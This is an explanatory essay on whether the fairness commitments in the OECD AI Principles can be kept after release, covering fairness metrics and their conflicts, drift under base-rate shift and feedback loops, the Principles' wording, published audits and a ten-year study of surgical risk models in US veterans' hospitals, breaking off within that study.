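# Whether the fairness commitments in the OECD AI Principles and similar documents can be kept for as long as a system is in use

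## What a fairness test measures and how its result can change after release

Public bodies, banks, hospitals and courts use statistical models to decide or help decide whom to investigate, lend to, treat or detain. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such systems treat different groups of people alike. Under the AI Principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, those who build and run AI systems should respect fairness throughout a system's lifecycle, from planning and design through operation and monitoring to retirement. But developers usually test for fairness only once, before release, and people then rely on the result. How long that result stays true depends on what the test measured.

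### The confusion matrix and four fairness metrics

A model may make a yes-or-no prediction about each person, such as whether they will default on a loan or whether they have a disease, and flag those for whom it predicts yes. People for whom the true answer is yes are called positives, whether or not the outcome is welcome, and everyone else is a negative. Once the real outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four categories. True positives (TP) are positives the model flagged, and false negatives (FN) are positives it missed. False positives (FP) are negatives it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are negatives it did not flag.

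Statisticians call this two-by-two table the confusion matrix. A fairness test fills in one matrix for each group, calculates the same statistic from each matrix, and compares the results. That statistic is called a fairness metric. The difference between the groups is the fairness gap, and a gap of zero is called parity.

| Criterion | What must be equal in both groups | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Selection-rate parity (also demographic or statistical parity) | The share of the group that the model flags | (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + TN + FN) |
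| Error-rate parity (also equalised odds) | The true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) | TPR = TP / (TP + FN); FPR = FP / (FP + TN) |
| Predictive parity | The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are right | PPV = TP / (TP + FP) |
| Group calibration | The meaning of each score: of people with score s, a share s are positives | P(positive, given score s and group) = s |

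Calibration applies to a score, while the other three criteria apply to the flag produced by setting a cut-off on the score. A score can be well calibrated in both groups and still fail predictive parity once a cut-off is set. Suppose the cut-off is 50%, and the people above it mostly have scores near 60% in one group and near 90% in the other. Even if every score is correct, a flag is right far more often in the second group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines all four criteria for scores that predict reoffending. It uses a slightly weaker form of calibration, in which people with the same score must reoffend at the same rate in both groups, but that rate need not match the score.

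The metrics also differ in the data they require. Selection rates require only a count of flags, while the others require true outcomes, which may not be known for years, if ever. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, say this is why many legal and professional frameworks, including the discrimination test of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, rely on selection-rate parity.

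The right fairness metric depends on what happens to the people the model flags. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a few examples. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, the share of positives missed in each group may matter most. For a decision to detain, equal false positive rates take priority, because each false positive is a person in custody who would not have offended. A physician who applies one cut-off to a clinical score needs calibration, because without it the same score means different things for different patients.

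### Why the metrics conflict

The choice of fairness criterion matters partly because a model generally cannot satisfy all the criteria at once when groups have different base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the predicted outcome is true.

The dispute that made this widely known concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was right equally often in both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both statements held. They are connected by an identity that follows from the four cells of the matrix, with p for the base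 rate:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their true positive rates and false positive rates cannot both be equal across the groups. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal PPV and equal true positive rates, the false positive rate for Black defendants would be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. Adjusting COMPAS to equalize the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would have made the true positive rates unequal.

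*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a parallel result for scores. If a score is calibrated within each group, and both groups have the same average score among positives and the same average score among negatives, then either the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction. The proof makes no assumption about the scoring method, so it covers a panel of human experts as well as an algorithm.

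Selection-rate parity conflicts with error-rate parity for a simpler reason. The share of a group that the model flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If groups A and B have the same two error rates, subtracting one share from the other leaves

selection gap = (base rate of B − base rate of A) × (TPR − FPR)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the model flags positives no more often than negatives, so it works no better than chance. Bargh and colleagues illustrate the gap with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applications, so being flagged is good for the applicant. In their example, 33% of 6,000 experienced workers and 10% of 2,000 young workers would repay on time. A model that preselects 70% of good payers and 30% of bad payers in both groups preselects 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young workers. To preselect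 30% of each group while still finding 70% of the good payers, the bank would have to preselect 10% of the bad payers among experienced workers and 26% among young workers.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) derives these conflicts in one framework. When two groups have different base rates, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy any two of selection parity, error-rate parity and calibration at every cut-off. The paper's main theorem is that whenever the two groups' data differ at all, a model can pass any finite list of criteria and still fail another that is not on the list. If a promise of "fairness" names no metric, testers can therefore choose one that the system passes.

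Some researchers think that the impossibility results exaggerate the practical difficulty. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which allowing small gaps left many models that were approximately fair on the conflicting metrics. This is compatible with the theorems, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which implies that for any given difference in base rates, the conflict returns once the tolerance is small enough. Matsui Smola and Smola find that the further apart the base rates are, the more fairness a designer must give up for the same predictive signal. Base rates can change while a system is in use, so a compromise that fitted them at release may not fit them three years later.

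### A fixed model and a rising base rate

In a simple example, a model has a true positive rate of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 0.10 for both group A and group B. Each group has 1,000 people and a base rate of 20% at release. Group B's base rate later rises to 40%, while group A's doesn't change.

| | Group A throughout, and group B at release | Group B after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Positives | 200 | 400 |
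| True positives | 160 | 320 |
| False negatives | 40 | 80 |
| False positives | 80 | 60 |
| True negatives | 720 | 540 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share the model flags | 24% | 38% |
| Share of flags that are right | 67% | 84% |

At release, the model satisfies selection-rate, error-rate and predictive parity together, which is possible only because the two groups' base rates are equal. After one group's base rate rises from 0.20 to 0.40, the model and its error rates are unchanged, but the groups' selection rates differ by 14 percentage points and their predictive values by about 17.5. The selection gap is the difference in base rates (0.40 − 0.20) multiplied by the difference between the true and false positive rates (0.80 − 0.10).

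Whether B's members have grounds for complaint depends on the metric. If a flag starts a fraud inquiry, people in B now face inquiries more than one and a half times as often as people in A, but an innocent person in either group still has the same one-in-ten chance of being falsely accused. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same records about whether the system had stayed fair, if one tested selection rates and the other tested error rates. A change in the gap between groups while a system is in use is called fairness drift, and researchers have observed it in surgical risk models at US veterans' hospitals.

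### The theorem on group-specific base-rate shift

This example is one case of a general result that Asiaee and Aryan (2026) proved in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They assume that the proportion of positives to negatives can change within each group, but that the mix of features among the positives stays the same, as does the mix among the negatives. In symbols, P(X given Y and A) stays fixed while P(Y = 1 given A) may change, where X is a person's features, Y is the outcome and A is the group.

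A fixed model turns features into a flag. If the features of group B's positives have the same distribution as at release, the model flags the same share of them, so B's true positive rate is unchanged. The same reasoning applied to the negatives shows that B's false positive rate is unchanged too. Any parity or gap in error rates at release therefore persists. The selection rate is an average of the true and false positive rates weighted by the base rate, so it changes linearly with the base rate. The predictive value of a flag changes nonlinearly, so a small change in the base rate can sometimes change it a lot.

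The model's scores also stop being calibrated when the base rate changes. Asiaee and Aryan give the standard formula for correcting them. In the example, if the scores were calibrated at release, the formula gives a member of group B with a score of 30% a true risk of about 53% once the base rate has doubled.

A further theorem in the same paper states when selection-rate parity can survive a change in base rates by luck. If a model does better than chance in both groups, parity can hold both before and after the change only if the two base rates change in one particular proportion, which the model's error rates determine. In the example, group A's base rate would also have had to rise by exactly 20 points. Predictive parity has a similar condition, but the required relation between the base rates is curved, and it is even less likely to hold by coincidence.

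In Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the error-rate gap stayed near 0.03 however the base rates changed, while the selection gap grew from almost nothing to more than 0.2. They generated the data so that their assumption held, so the results confirm the algebra but do not show how often real changes fit that assumption. Resetting the cut-offs to bring selection rates back together reduced the selection gap from 0.106 to 0.020 but raised the error-rate gap from 0.029 to about 0.15.

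The assumption is plausible when the same kind of case becomes more common, but much less so when the base rate rises because people near the borderline have crossed it. In a recession, some borrowers who default will look on paper just like borrowers who used to repay, and a model built on the old pattern will miss them. Medical statisticians have long known a version of this problem, which *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes. Most diseases lie on a continuum, and tests err most often for people close to the cut-off, whose number changes with the population. When the paper's simulations moved a whole population along such a continuum, the true positive rate and the false positive rate both changed with prevalence.

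Field evidence agrees, though less uniformly. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, about a third of which had a statistically significant association between prevalence and one of the error rates. In the pooled analysis, the false positive rate rose by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional point of prevalence. At that rate, a 20-point rise in B's base rate in the worked example would lift its false positive rate from 10% to between 12% and 20%, and error-rate parity would fail along with the rest. The theorem is best read as showing which metrics might last, and error rates still need to be measured.

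### Five routes to a different result

A rising base rate is an example of distribution shift, in which the people, data or outcomes a system is used on differ from those on which its developers built and tested it. A fairness result can change because the population, data or labels change, because someone updates or replaces the model, because people use the system differently, or because the system's own decisions alter the data it later receives.

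Besides base rates, the mix of people within each group can change. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, trained a model to predict long stays in general intensive care units and then tested it on patients in cardiac units of the same hospital. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was about 7 points in both settings. But the model served patients aged 45 to 64 relatively badly in the general units and relatively well in the cardiac units, a change that anyone tracking only the size of the gap would have missed.

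A fairness test's result can change after release because the inputs or the recorded outcomes change, even if the people stay the same. A hospital may buy new cameras, an agency may reword a form, or a new team of clinicians may apply a diagnosis more readily. In *Analysing the Impact of Data Distribution Shifts on Model Fairness*, Motta, Li and colleagues simulated 2,000 loan applicants whose approval at first depended only on income, and a model trained on them gave age almost no weight. They then changed the data so that older applicants tended to have lower incomes and approval also depended on age. The old model became less accurate and less fair. A model retrained for accuracy put a substantial negative weight on age, and retraining for either accuracy or fairness made the other worse.

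These changes often happen together. Schrouff and colleagues also tested a model that identifies skin conditions from photographs, trained on cases from 17 sites in two US states. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, the mix of conditions was different, and the images differed even for patients of the same age and sex with the same condition. The theorem's assumption therefore didn't hold. Nor did the overall distribution of features within each group stay the same, as it must for a selection gap to carry over. The study compared places rather than periods, but it gives an idea of how large the effect can be when several things change at once.

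Providers, the organisations that develop or supply systems, retrain and replace their models, usually to maintain overall accuracy, and this can change the result of a fairness test. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, cite a long-running clinical evaluation in which updates could narrow gaps between groups, widen them or leave them unchanged. They also warn that a gap can close without benefiting anyone, as when a model finds 80% of positives in one group and 70% in the other, and an update lowers the first figure to 70%. A report on an update therefore needs to give the rate for each group as well as the difference.

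A deployer, the organisation that uses a system to make or support decisions, can change the outcome without changing the code, either by moving the cut-off or by changing the consequences of a high-risk label. Chouldechova found that COMPAS, which gives scores from 1 to 10, satisfied predictive parity only for high-risk cut-offs of 4 or more, so a court that adopted a lower cut-off would lose the property that Northpointe had defended. In Chouldechova's model of sentencing, a high-risk label brings a longer term, and the average difference in punishment between two groups of people who do not reoffend is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the extra time. With a gap of 20 percentage points, the average difference is 0.2 years if the label adds one year and a full year if it adds five. In programmes that use risk scores to decide who gets help, the label is a benefit, so the group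 with the higher false positive rate gains from errors that would harm it in court.

A bank that refuses people loans also keeps them from building a credit history, so its refusals become part of the evidence for later decisions. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) describes this effect in its review of earlier work. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the usual evaluation methods leave out such feedback loops.

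*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to show how a feedback loop can run away. A police force has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, in proportion to the crimes on record. Each day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back, adding another of the same colour if the visit turns up a crime. Suppose a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time. Starting from equal numbers, the new balls arrive in the ratio 10 to 11, which pulls B's share towards 52%. The officer then visits B more often and finds more crime there for that reason alone, which pulls the share towards 55%, and so on. Ensign and colleagues proved that the process ends with every patrol going to B. If the crime rates are equal, the long-run split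 is random, and its odds depend on the number of balls of each colour at the start.

Ensign and colleagues then ran their urn model with figures for two areas of Oakland, California. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but the simulation ended up sending 100% there. Adding crimes reported by residents, which do not depend on where officers patrol, reduced the error but did not remove it. Discarding some of the crimes that patrols discovered corrected the error. The more often patrols visit an area, the larger the share of its discovered crimes the system ignores. This correction assumes that discovered and reported crimes follow the true crime rates, an assumption they doubt.

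This kind of loop also damages the evidence a later fairness test would use. The records come from places the police chose to visit, just as data on reoffending exist only for released prisoners. An auditor who took the base rates from those records would conclude that crime really was much higher in B.

Nobody can safely assume which group a feedback loop will harm. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Over that period, predictive software was fairer on average than hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers where past crime was highest, but the software's bias grew faster. In some runs it drifted towards over-policing White neighbourhoods, contrary to what earlier studies of other cities had suggested.

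## What the OECD AI Principles and similar documents commit anyone to

A system can pass a fairness test at release and fail the same test a year later, even if nobody has changed its code. Whether anyone then has to notice and act depends on what the people who build and run such systems have committed to. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first AI standard that governments agreed on. It contains five principles for those who build and run AI systems and five recommendations for governments. As of December 2023, 46 governments adhered to it, comprising the OECD's 38 members and eight others, including Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Singapore (OECD, 2024). The OECD's Council updated the definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised much of the rest in May 2024.

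### The wording and its revision

Under Principle 1.2(a), "AI actors" should respect the rule of law, human rights, and democratic and human-centred values "throughout the AI system lifecycle". These values include non-discrimination, equality and fairness. The last two phases of the lifecycle are "operate and monitor" and "retire/decommission". An AI actor is anyone who plays an active role in the lifecycle, including those who "deploy or operate AI", so a bank that licenses a credit model and the firm that built it are both AI actors.

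Two other principles also cover what happens after release. Under Principle 1.5, on accountability, AI actors should answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for respecting the other principles. They should keep records that let someone analyse a system's outputs later, and they should manage risks, including "harmful bias", in each phase of the system's life "on an ongoing basis". Under Principle 1.4(b), people should have ways to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or shows "undesired behaviour".

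The OECD's earlier text differed from the current one in several places that affect fairness.

| | Before May 2024 | Since May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Heading of Principle 1.2 | "Human-centred values and fairness" | Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, "including fairness and privacy" |
| Place of non-discrimination in the list of values | After freedom, dignity, autonomy and privacy | First |
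| Lifecycle | Four phases, the last being operation and monitoring; retirement is a decision within that phase | Seven phases, with retirement as a phase of its own |
| Principle that covers risk management | 1.4, robustness, security and safety | 1.5, accountability |
| Timing of risk management | "on a continuous basis" | "on an ongoing basis" |
| Type of bias | "bias" | "harmful bias" |
| Overriding, repairing or decommissioning | No provision | Principle 1.4(b) |

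The commitment to the whole lifecycle predates the May 2024 revision. The earlier Principle 1.2 had the same phrase, and the lifecycle already included an operation and monitoring phase. The more important change was that the OECD moved risk management out of the principle on robustness, security and safety, because traceability and risk management apply to all the principles and all phases of the lifecycle. Under the old placement, a reader could take bias for a question of engineering reliability. The duty to manage bias is now in the same principle as accountability for fairness.

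Other edits loosened the wording. "Ongoing" replaced "continuous", which suggests monitoring without a break, so checks at intervals could now be enough. The OECD's list of revisions does not mention this change, and it may be a matter of style. The OECD added "harmful" deliberately, to cover only bias that leads to unfairness or discrimination, or reinforces stereotypes and inequalities. That is reasonable, because a screening programme that invites older people more often than younger ones is biased only in a statistical sense. But someone now has to judge that a gap is harmful before the duty applies. In the earlier example of a rising base rate, a deployer could call the selection gap an accurate reflection of the base rates, an auditor could call it discrimination, and the OECD's wording would not settle which of them is right.

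The OECD said it added Principle 1.4(b) because of the risk of humans losing control over AI systems, a main topic at the United Kingdom's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The provision might still seem to supply the remedy for a system that has become unfair, since a widening fairness gap fits the words "undesired behaviour".

### The argument that fairness is a continuing obligation

A continuing obligation is a duty to keep a system fair, and to find out whether it is, for as long as people use it. The OECD's text supports such a duty through the following argument:

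1. AI actors should respect fairness throughout a system's lifecycle.
2. The lifecycle includes operation and monitoring and lasts until retirement, and whoever operates the system is an AI actor.
3. Operators should therefore respect fairness for as long as they use the system.
4. A system's fairness can change during use, so a test before release cannot show that the system is still fair.
5. AI actors should manage the risk of harmful bias in every phase, and they are accountable for respecting fairness.
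6. Nobody can manage a risk, or account for it, without finding out how large it is.
7. AI actors should therefore keep checking fairness during use and act on what they find.

Most of these steps come from the text. The claim that fairness can change during use rests on the theory and experiments in the previous section. A reluctant deployer would contest the claim that managing a risk requires measuring it, because the Principles don't require anyone to compare outcomes between groups. But a fairness gap appears only when someone adds up the cases by group. The deployer might say that it manages bias by having an official review each decision and by letting people appeal, but a reviewer sees only one case at a time.

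The OECD's explanation of accountability also supports the argument. The OECD expects organisations to ensure that their systems function properly throughout the lifecycle, to demonstrate this through their actions and decisions, and to respond to a bad outcome by working for a better one in future. An operator who stopped measuring at release would have little evidence that the system still functioned properly.

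### What the text leaves open

The Recommendation's list of definitions does not include fairness. The Principles also set no metric, threshold or interval between checks. One bank might compare approval rates every month and another compare error rates every five years, and both could describe their risk management as ongoing. If either found a gap, the text would not help it decide whether the gap was too large.

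The Principles also do not divide the work between provider and deployer. When a hospital buys a risk model, the hospital knows what happened to its patients, but the provider holds the code and can retrain the model, so neither can both detect and correct a fairness gap alone. AI actors should implement the Principles "according to their respective roles", but the Principles do not specify whose role it is to look for such gaps. The 2024 revision added co-operation between AI actors, suppliers and users, but only "as appropriate".

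Similar qualifiers run through the rest of the text. Risk management depends on the actors' roles, the context and "their ability to act", so a small clinic that treats forty patients a year from a minority group could reasonably say that it cannot estimate a gap. Accountability and safeguards must be "consistent with the state of the art". This qualifier can also raise the standard, because once methods for detecting fairness drift become routine, an operator who ignores them falls behind it. Principle 1.2(a), which names fairness, has no such qualifier of its own, and the limits apply mostly to what actors must do about fairness.

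The OECD's Council adopted the Principles as a Recommendation, which the OECD describes as "not legally binding" and as a "political commitment", with an expectation that Adherents "will do their best" to implement it. Decisions, by contrast, bind every OECD member that does not abstain. The Council recommends that the Adherents, which are governments, promote and implement the Principles, but it only "calls on" AI actors to do the same. A company that never checks its system again after release has therefore broken no promise to the OECD, unless it adopted the Principles itself. Oversight of the governments is also infrequent, since the responsible committee must report on implementation within five years of the revision and then at least every ten years.

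### The case for a vague text

The OECD wanted a standard "flexible enough to stand the test of time", and there is a good argument for that flexibility. The Recommendation covers credit scores, diagnostic tools, chatbots and systems that nobody had built in 2019. No single fairness metric or fixed threshold would suit all of them. Governments that disagree about what equality requires can still agree to pursue it, and their legislatures and regulators can then write more precise rules for each field.

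The OECD found that some countries had begun to turn the Principles into binding law. Its examples included the European Union's AI Act, which requires monitoring of high-risk systems after they reach the market. Israel and the United Kingdom drew on the Principles for non-binding rules that leave the details to regulators in each sector.

The defence holds where someone other than the organisation running the system specifies the metric, threshold and interval. Otherwise that organisation chooses them, and it has an interest in choosing ones it can meet. Some governments told the OECD that their main difficulty was turning such high-level principles into practical measures. Several thought the Principles might not be enough to deal with AI's risks without regulation or other measures.

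### A duty to succeed or a duty to keep trying

Lawyers distinguish duties of result from duties of effort. A courier who promises delivery by noon breaks the promise if the parcel arrives at one o'clock, however hard the courier tried. A doctor usually promises competent treatment, and keeps that promise even if the patient does not recover. A commitment to fairness could be a duty of result, which would require the system to be fair at every moment of its use, or a duty of effort, which would require those responsible to keep checking the system and to respond to what they find.

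Parts of the text point towards a duty of result. To "respect" non-discrimination ordinarily means not to discriminate, whatever the intention. *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026), written later to help companies apply the Principles, calls them "not just principles, but outcomes" against which to assess risk. But the provisions on what to do after release describe activities, such as managing risks, keeping records and having ways to repair a system. In the same guidance, the OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement" and says it does not expect companies to resolve every risk at once.

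On balance, the text supports a duty to try to achieve fairness, with the effort judged against that goal. The conflict between fairness metrics also supports this reading, because nobody could keep a promise to achieve fairness in every sense. A promise to keep one stated gap below a stated size could be tested, but the Principles contain no such promise.

A duty of effort can still be breached. A deployer who finds a widening fairness gap and responds has kept the duty, while one who never checks has breached it, even if the system happens to stay fair. An inspector can establish that breach fairly easily by asking for the test records, without first settling which metric was right. If no metric is required, though, an inspector would struggle to show a breach by a deployer who makes only a token effort, such as repeating the same flattering test every year.

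### The 2026 guidance for companies

The 2026 guidance is the OECD's most detailed account of what effort involves. It combines the AI Principles with the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises and describes due diligence as an "ongoing process" with six steps: adopting policies, identifying harms, stopping or reducing them, tracking the results, reporting, and providing remedies. The OECD's glossary describes monitoring as continuous and tracking as periodic, and lists third-party audits as one form of tracking.

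The guidance fills some of the gaps in the Principles, for instance with a rule for dividing responsibility. Under this rule, a company that causes a harm should stop it and remedy it, and one that contributes to a harm should end and remedy its contribution. A company connected to the harm only through a business partner should use its influence over that partner. For the hospital's risk model, who must act would depend on who caused the unfairness, so somebody would still have to investigate.

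The OECD's practical examples include monitoring "for data and model drift", tracking performance "against agreed metrics", and documenting the thresholds that trigger a response. Companies should also prepare a response plan before deployment, and should responsibly stop using a system when it is causing severe harm. These steps are close to what a continuing fairness check needs. But the examples on drift and performance appear under security, safety and robustness, and neither mentions comparing groups. A company could follow both and still miss a widening gap in accuracy between groups if its overall accuracy held steady.

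Companies also set their own risk thresholds and decide which risks to deal with first, according to severity and likelihood. Bias can rank high, since one of the OECD's examples of a harm with wide reach is a biased welfare system that leads to thousands of families having their aid cancelled. Companies should be able to show that they have a credible process for setting priorities and that they are making progress against "time-bound targets", the nearest the guidance comes to a deadline.

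OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that had lobbied for stronger wording, criticised the final text for failing to identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The OECD had left them out so that the guidance would not go out of date, and it expects each company to identify its own risks. A company that does not think to look for bias can therefore miss it.

The guidance is voluntary. It is written mainly for companies, so it applies more directly to the provider of a fraud-detection model than to the city welfare office that runs it. Governments that follow the guidelines for multinational enterprises maintain National Contact Points, offices that promote the guidelines and handle alleged violations, but the OECD keeps this process separate from legal liability and enforcement.

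### UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the G7

Other international documents differ from the OECD's mainly in whom they bind and which systems they cover. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty, so it legally binds the states that become parties to it, whereas OECD Adherents have a political obligation. It affects companies and agencies only through what those states require of them. The OECD noted that the treaty's final draft used the OECD's revised definitions of an AI system and its lifecycle, so the treaty also covers operation, monitoring and retirement. The Council of Europe's method for applying the treaty includes a risk analysis, an impact assessment, a plan for reducing harms and access to remedies.

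The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima Process, which the leaders of seven large economies endorsed in December 2023, is addressed to organisations that develop advanced AI systems. It grew out of the G7's work on generative AI and isn't aimed at older, simpler statistical models, such as those that score welfare claims or prisoners. Many of the systems in which researchers have found fairness gaps are of this older kind.

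The OECD AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence (2021) are both recommendations, and both must be made more specific before anyone can test a system against them. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) describe how their auditing group, Eticas, put the UNESCO document into practice using five risk categories: bias and fairness, privacy, reliability, governance, and security. The assessors then examined risks before, during and after a model processed data.

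### What governments have done

The OECD's evidence on implementation consists mostly of policies. Twice a year it invites national officials to report their governments' initiatives, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 of them from 70 jurisdictions. On this basis the OECD found progress on every principle. The count is evidence that governments have been active, but it doesn't measure whether any particular system has stayed fair.

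On fairness, the OECD found that governments had issued "primarily non-binding" guidelines and initiatives to reduce bias and promote human rights. But it also reported that Dutch public authorities must assess the effects of their algorithms on fundamental rights, and that Canadian federal institutions must complete and publish an impact assessment before launching an automated decision system. An assessment before launch is a one-time check unless something else requires the institution to repeat it. The same report describes governments' monitoring and evaluation of their own AI strategies as "still rare", which is not evidence of how often anyone monitors a system. Some governments asked for better monitoring of how the Principles are implemented, including benchmarks and case studies.

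### Published audits in the Global South

Published audits show more directly, though only roughly, how often outsiders check systems in use. Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia over the past decade. They counted fewer than twenty by anyone other than the system's own operators, and roughly ten to fifteen under the strictest definition. They found no fully published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. Latin America alone has 234 documented public-sector algorithms, and for most of them no information is available on whether they are still in use.

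The figure is approximate. It comes from auditors who treat audits and lighter assessments differently. Their own thirteen assessments in Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, together with more than a dozen by a Chilean university laboratory, would exceed twenty if all of them counted. These auditors also have an interest in the result, since they count some of their own work and recommend that funders require more audits. The figure would not include any unpublished internal checks. Even a total several times larger, however, would be small compared with the number of systems in use.

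Seven Latin American governments, including those of Brazil, Chile and Mexico, had adhered to the OECD's Recommendation by the end of 2023, so its political commitment already applied in much of the region. Galdon Clavell and Magaard attribute the shortage of audits to money and incentives, arguing that nobody with power over the systems has to audit them or pay for an audit. Brazil's national AI plan commits about 4.25 billion US dollars through 2028, with less than 0.5% going to oversight and governance.

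The few existing audits found problems a deployer would want to know about. Robot Laura predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate. It had handled more than 8.6 million patient visits in Brazil by 2021, when Eticas published an audit of it for the Inter-American Development Bank. Using 2,874 records from one hospital, the auditors found that among patients aged 18 to 39, 67.9% of positive predictions were correct for men but only 39.3% for women. The system also missed a larger share of the younger women who did deteriorate. The auditors recommended warning staff, recalibrating the model and publishing its error rates by group.

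In another audit, in 2019 and 2020, Eticas examined a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for risk and sent monthly lists of priority cases to local offices. The developers had left indigenous status out of the model, but it still predicted higher risks for indigenous children than for others, and the omission made this difference harder to monitor. The model also scored children aged 16 and 17, although its training and test data had excluded them, so no test before release could have shown how well it worked for that group. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it did not release it. Six years later, Galdon Clavell and Magaard did not know whether the government had made any of the recommended changes, and assumed the system was still in use.

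## Surgical risk models followed for ten years in US veterans' hospitals

The audit of Robot Laura compared young men and young women in a single set of records, so it measured the gap between them but could not show whether the gap was growing. Finding that out requires following a model for years, tracking every change to it and comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) did this for three surgical risk models in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, using records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

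### Earlier evidence from moving models between hospitals

Much of the earlier evidence came from moving models between hospitals. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at ten US hospitals and tested each model at the others. They compared the share of deaths a model missed among African American, Hispanic and Asian patients with the share it missed among everyone else. The median difference was about 9 percentage points, and in the middle half of the tests it ranged from 4.6 to 16.8. Which group fared worse varied between tests. The usual measures of overall performance did not predict where the gap would be large. In the intensive care model of Schrouff and colleagues, the accuracy gap between men and women rose from 1% in general units to 2.7% in cardiac units.

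Even when a model stays at one hospital, the patients it is used on change over the years. In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) looked for such changes in US data from 2015 to 2020. Of 1,010 prediction tasks, 9.7% showed a shift across the whole population, but 93.0% had at least one subgroup in which a shift occurred. Their algorithm searched for the affected subgroup, which need not be a race or a sex, so the second figure overstates how often fairness in the usual sense is at stake. It still suggests that overall performance can hide many changes within subgroups.

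Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) used the term fairness drift in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, but they raised it as a research question and had no measurements of it. The veterans' study reported measurements three years later.

### The cohort and the models

The American College of Surgeons offers a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of 13 complications after an operation. Surgeons use it to plan care and obtain informed consent. The College updates the calculator repeatedly, but Davis and colleagues note that it has not used fairness to decide when to update or to judge the new version.

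The researchers tested models they had built with a similar structure to the calculator, not the calculator itself. The models predicted three outcomes within 30 days of surgery: death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia. Each was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, and none used race or ethnicity as an input. The researchers trained the models on operations from 2013, setting aside a fifth of that year's cases for an initial test, and then ran them on 1,567,321 operations from 2014 to 2023. Every quarter, they compared predictions with outcomes for Black and White patients and for women and men.

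Accuracy and calibration are the two measures that matter most for the results. Accuracy is the share of patients for whom the model's yes-or-no prediction is right. It depends on a cut-off, which the team set at a predicted risk of 3.8% for death, 8.8% for readmission and 3.7% for pneumonia. The team measured calibration as the average distance between the predicted risks and the observed rates.

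When an outcome is this rare, accuracy depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. In the 2013 test, the pneumonia model correctly classified 80.8% of all patients and 81.0% of those who did not get pneumonia. Only 8.2% of the patients it flagged went on to get the disease. A widening accuracy gap in these models therefore means that the false positive rate has risen faster in one group than in the other, and it is poor evidence about missed cases.

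Each model ran in two versions, an original that never changed and one that could be recalibrated. For the second, software tracked calibration across all patients together and raised an alert when it worsened. A statistical test then selected the mildest adequate correction, which could be no change, a uniform shift in predicted risk, a shift combined with a rescaling, or a flexible curve. These corrections adjust the original forest's output without retraining it. Over the decade, the procedure recalibrated the death model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

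### Gaps by race

All three original models became less accurate and less well calibrated. The readmission model deteriorated most, and anyone monitoring its overall performance would have had good reason to intervene. But its fairness gaps between Black and White patients stayed stable, because it got worse for both groups at about the same pace.

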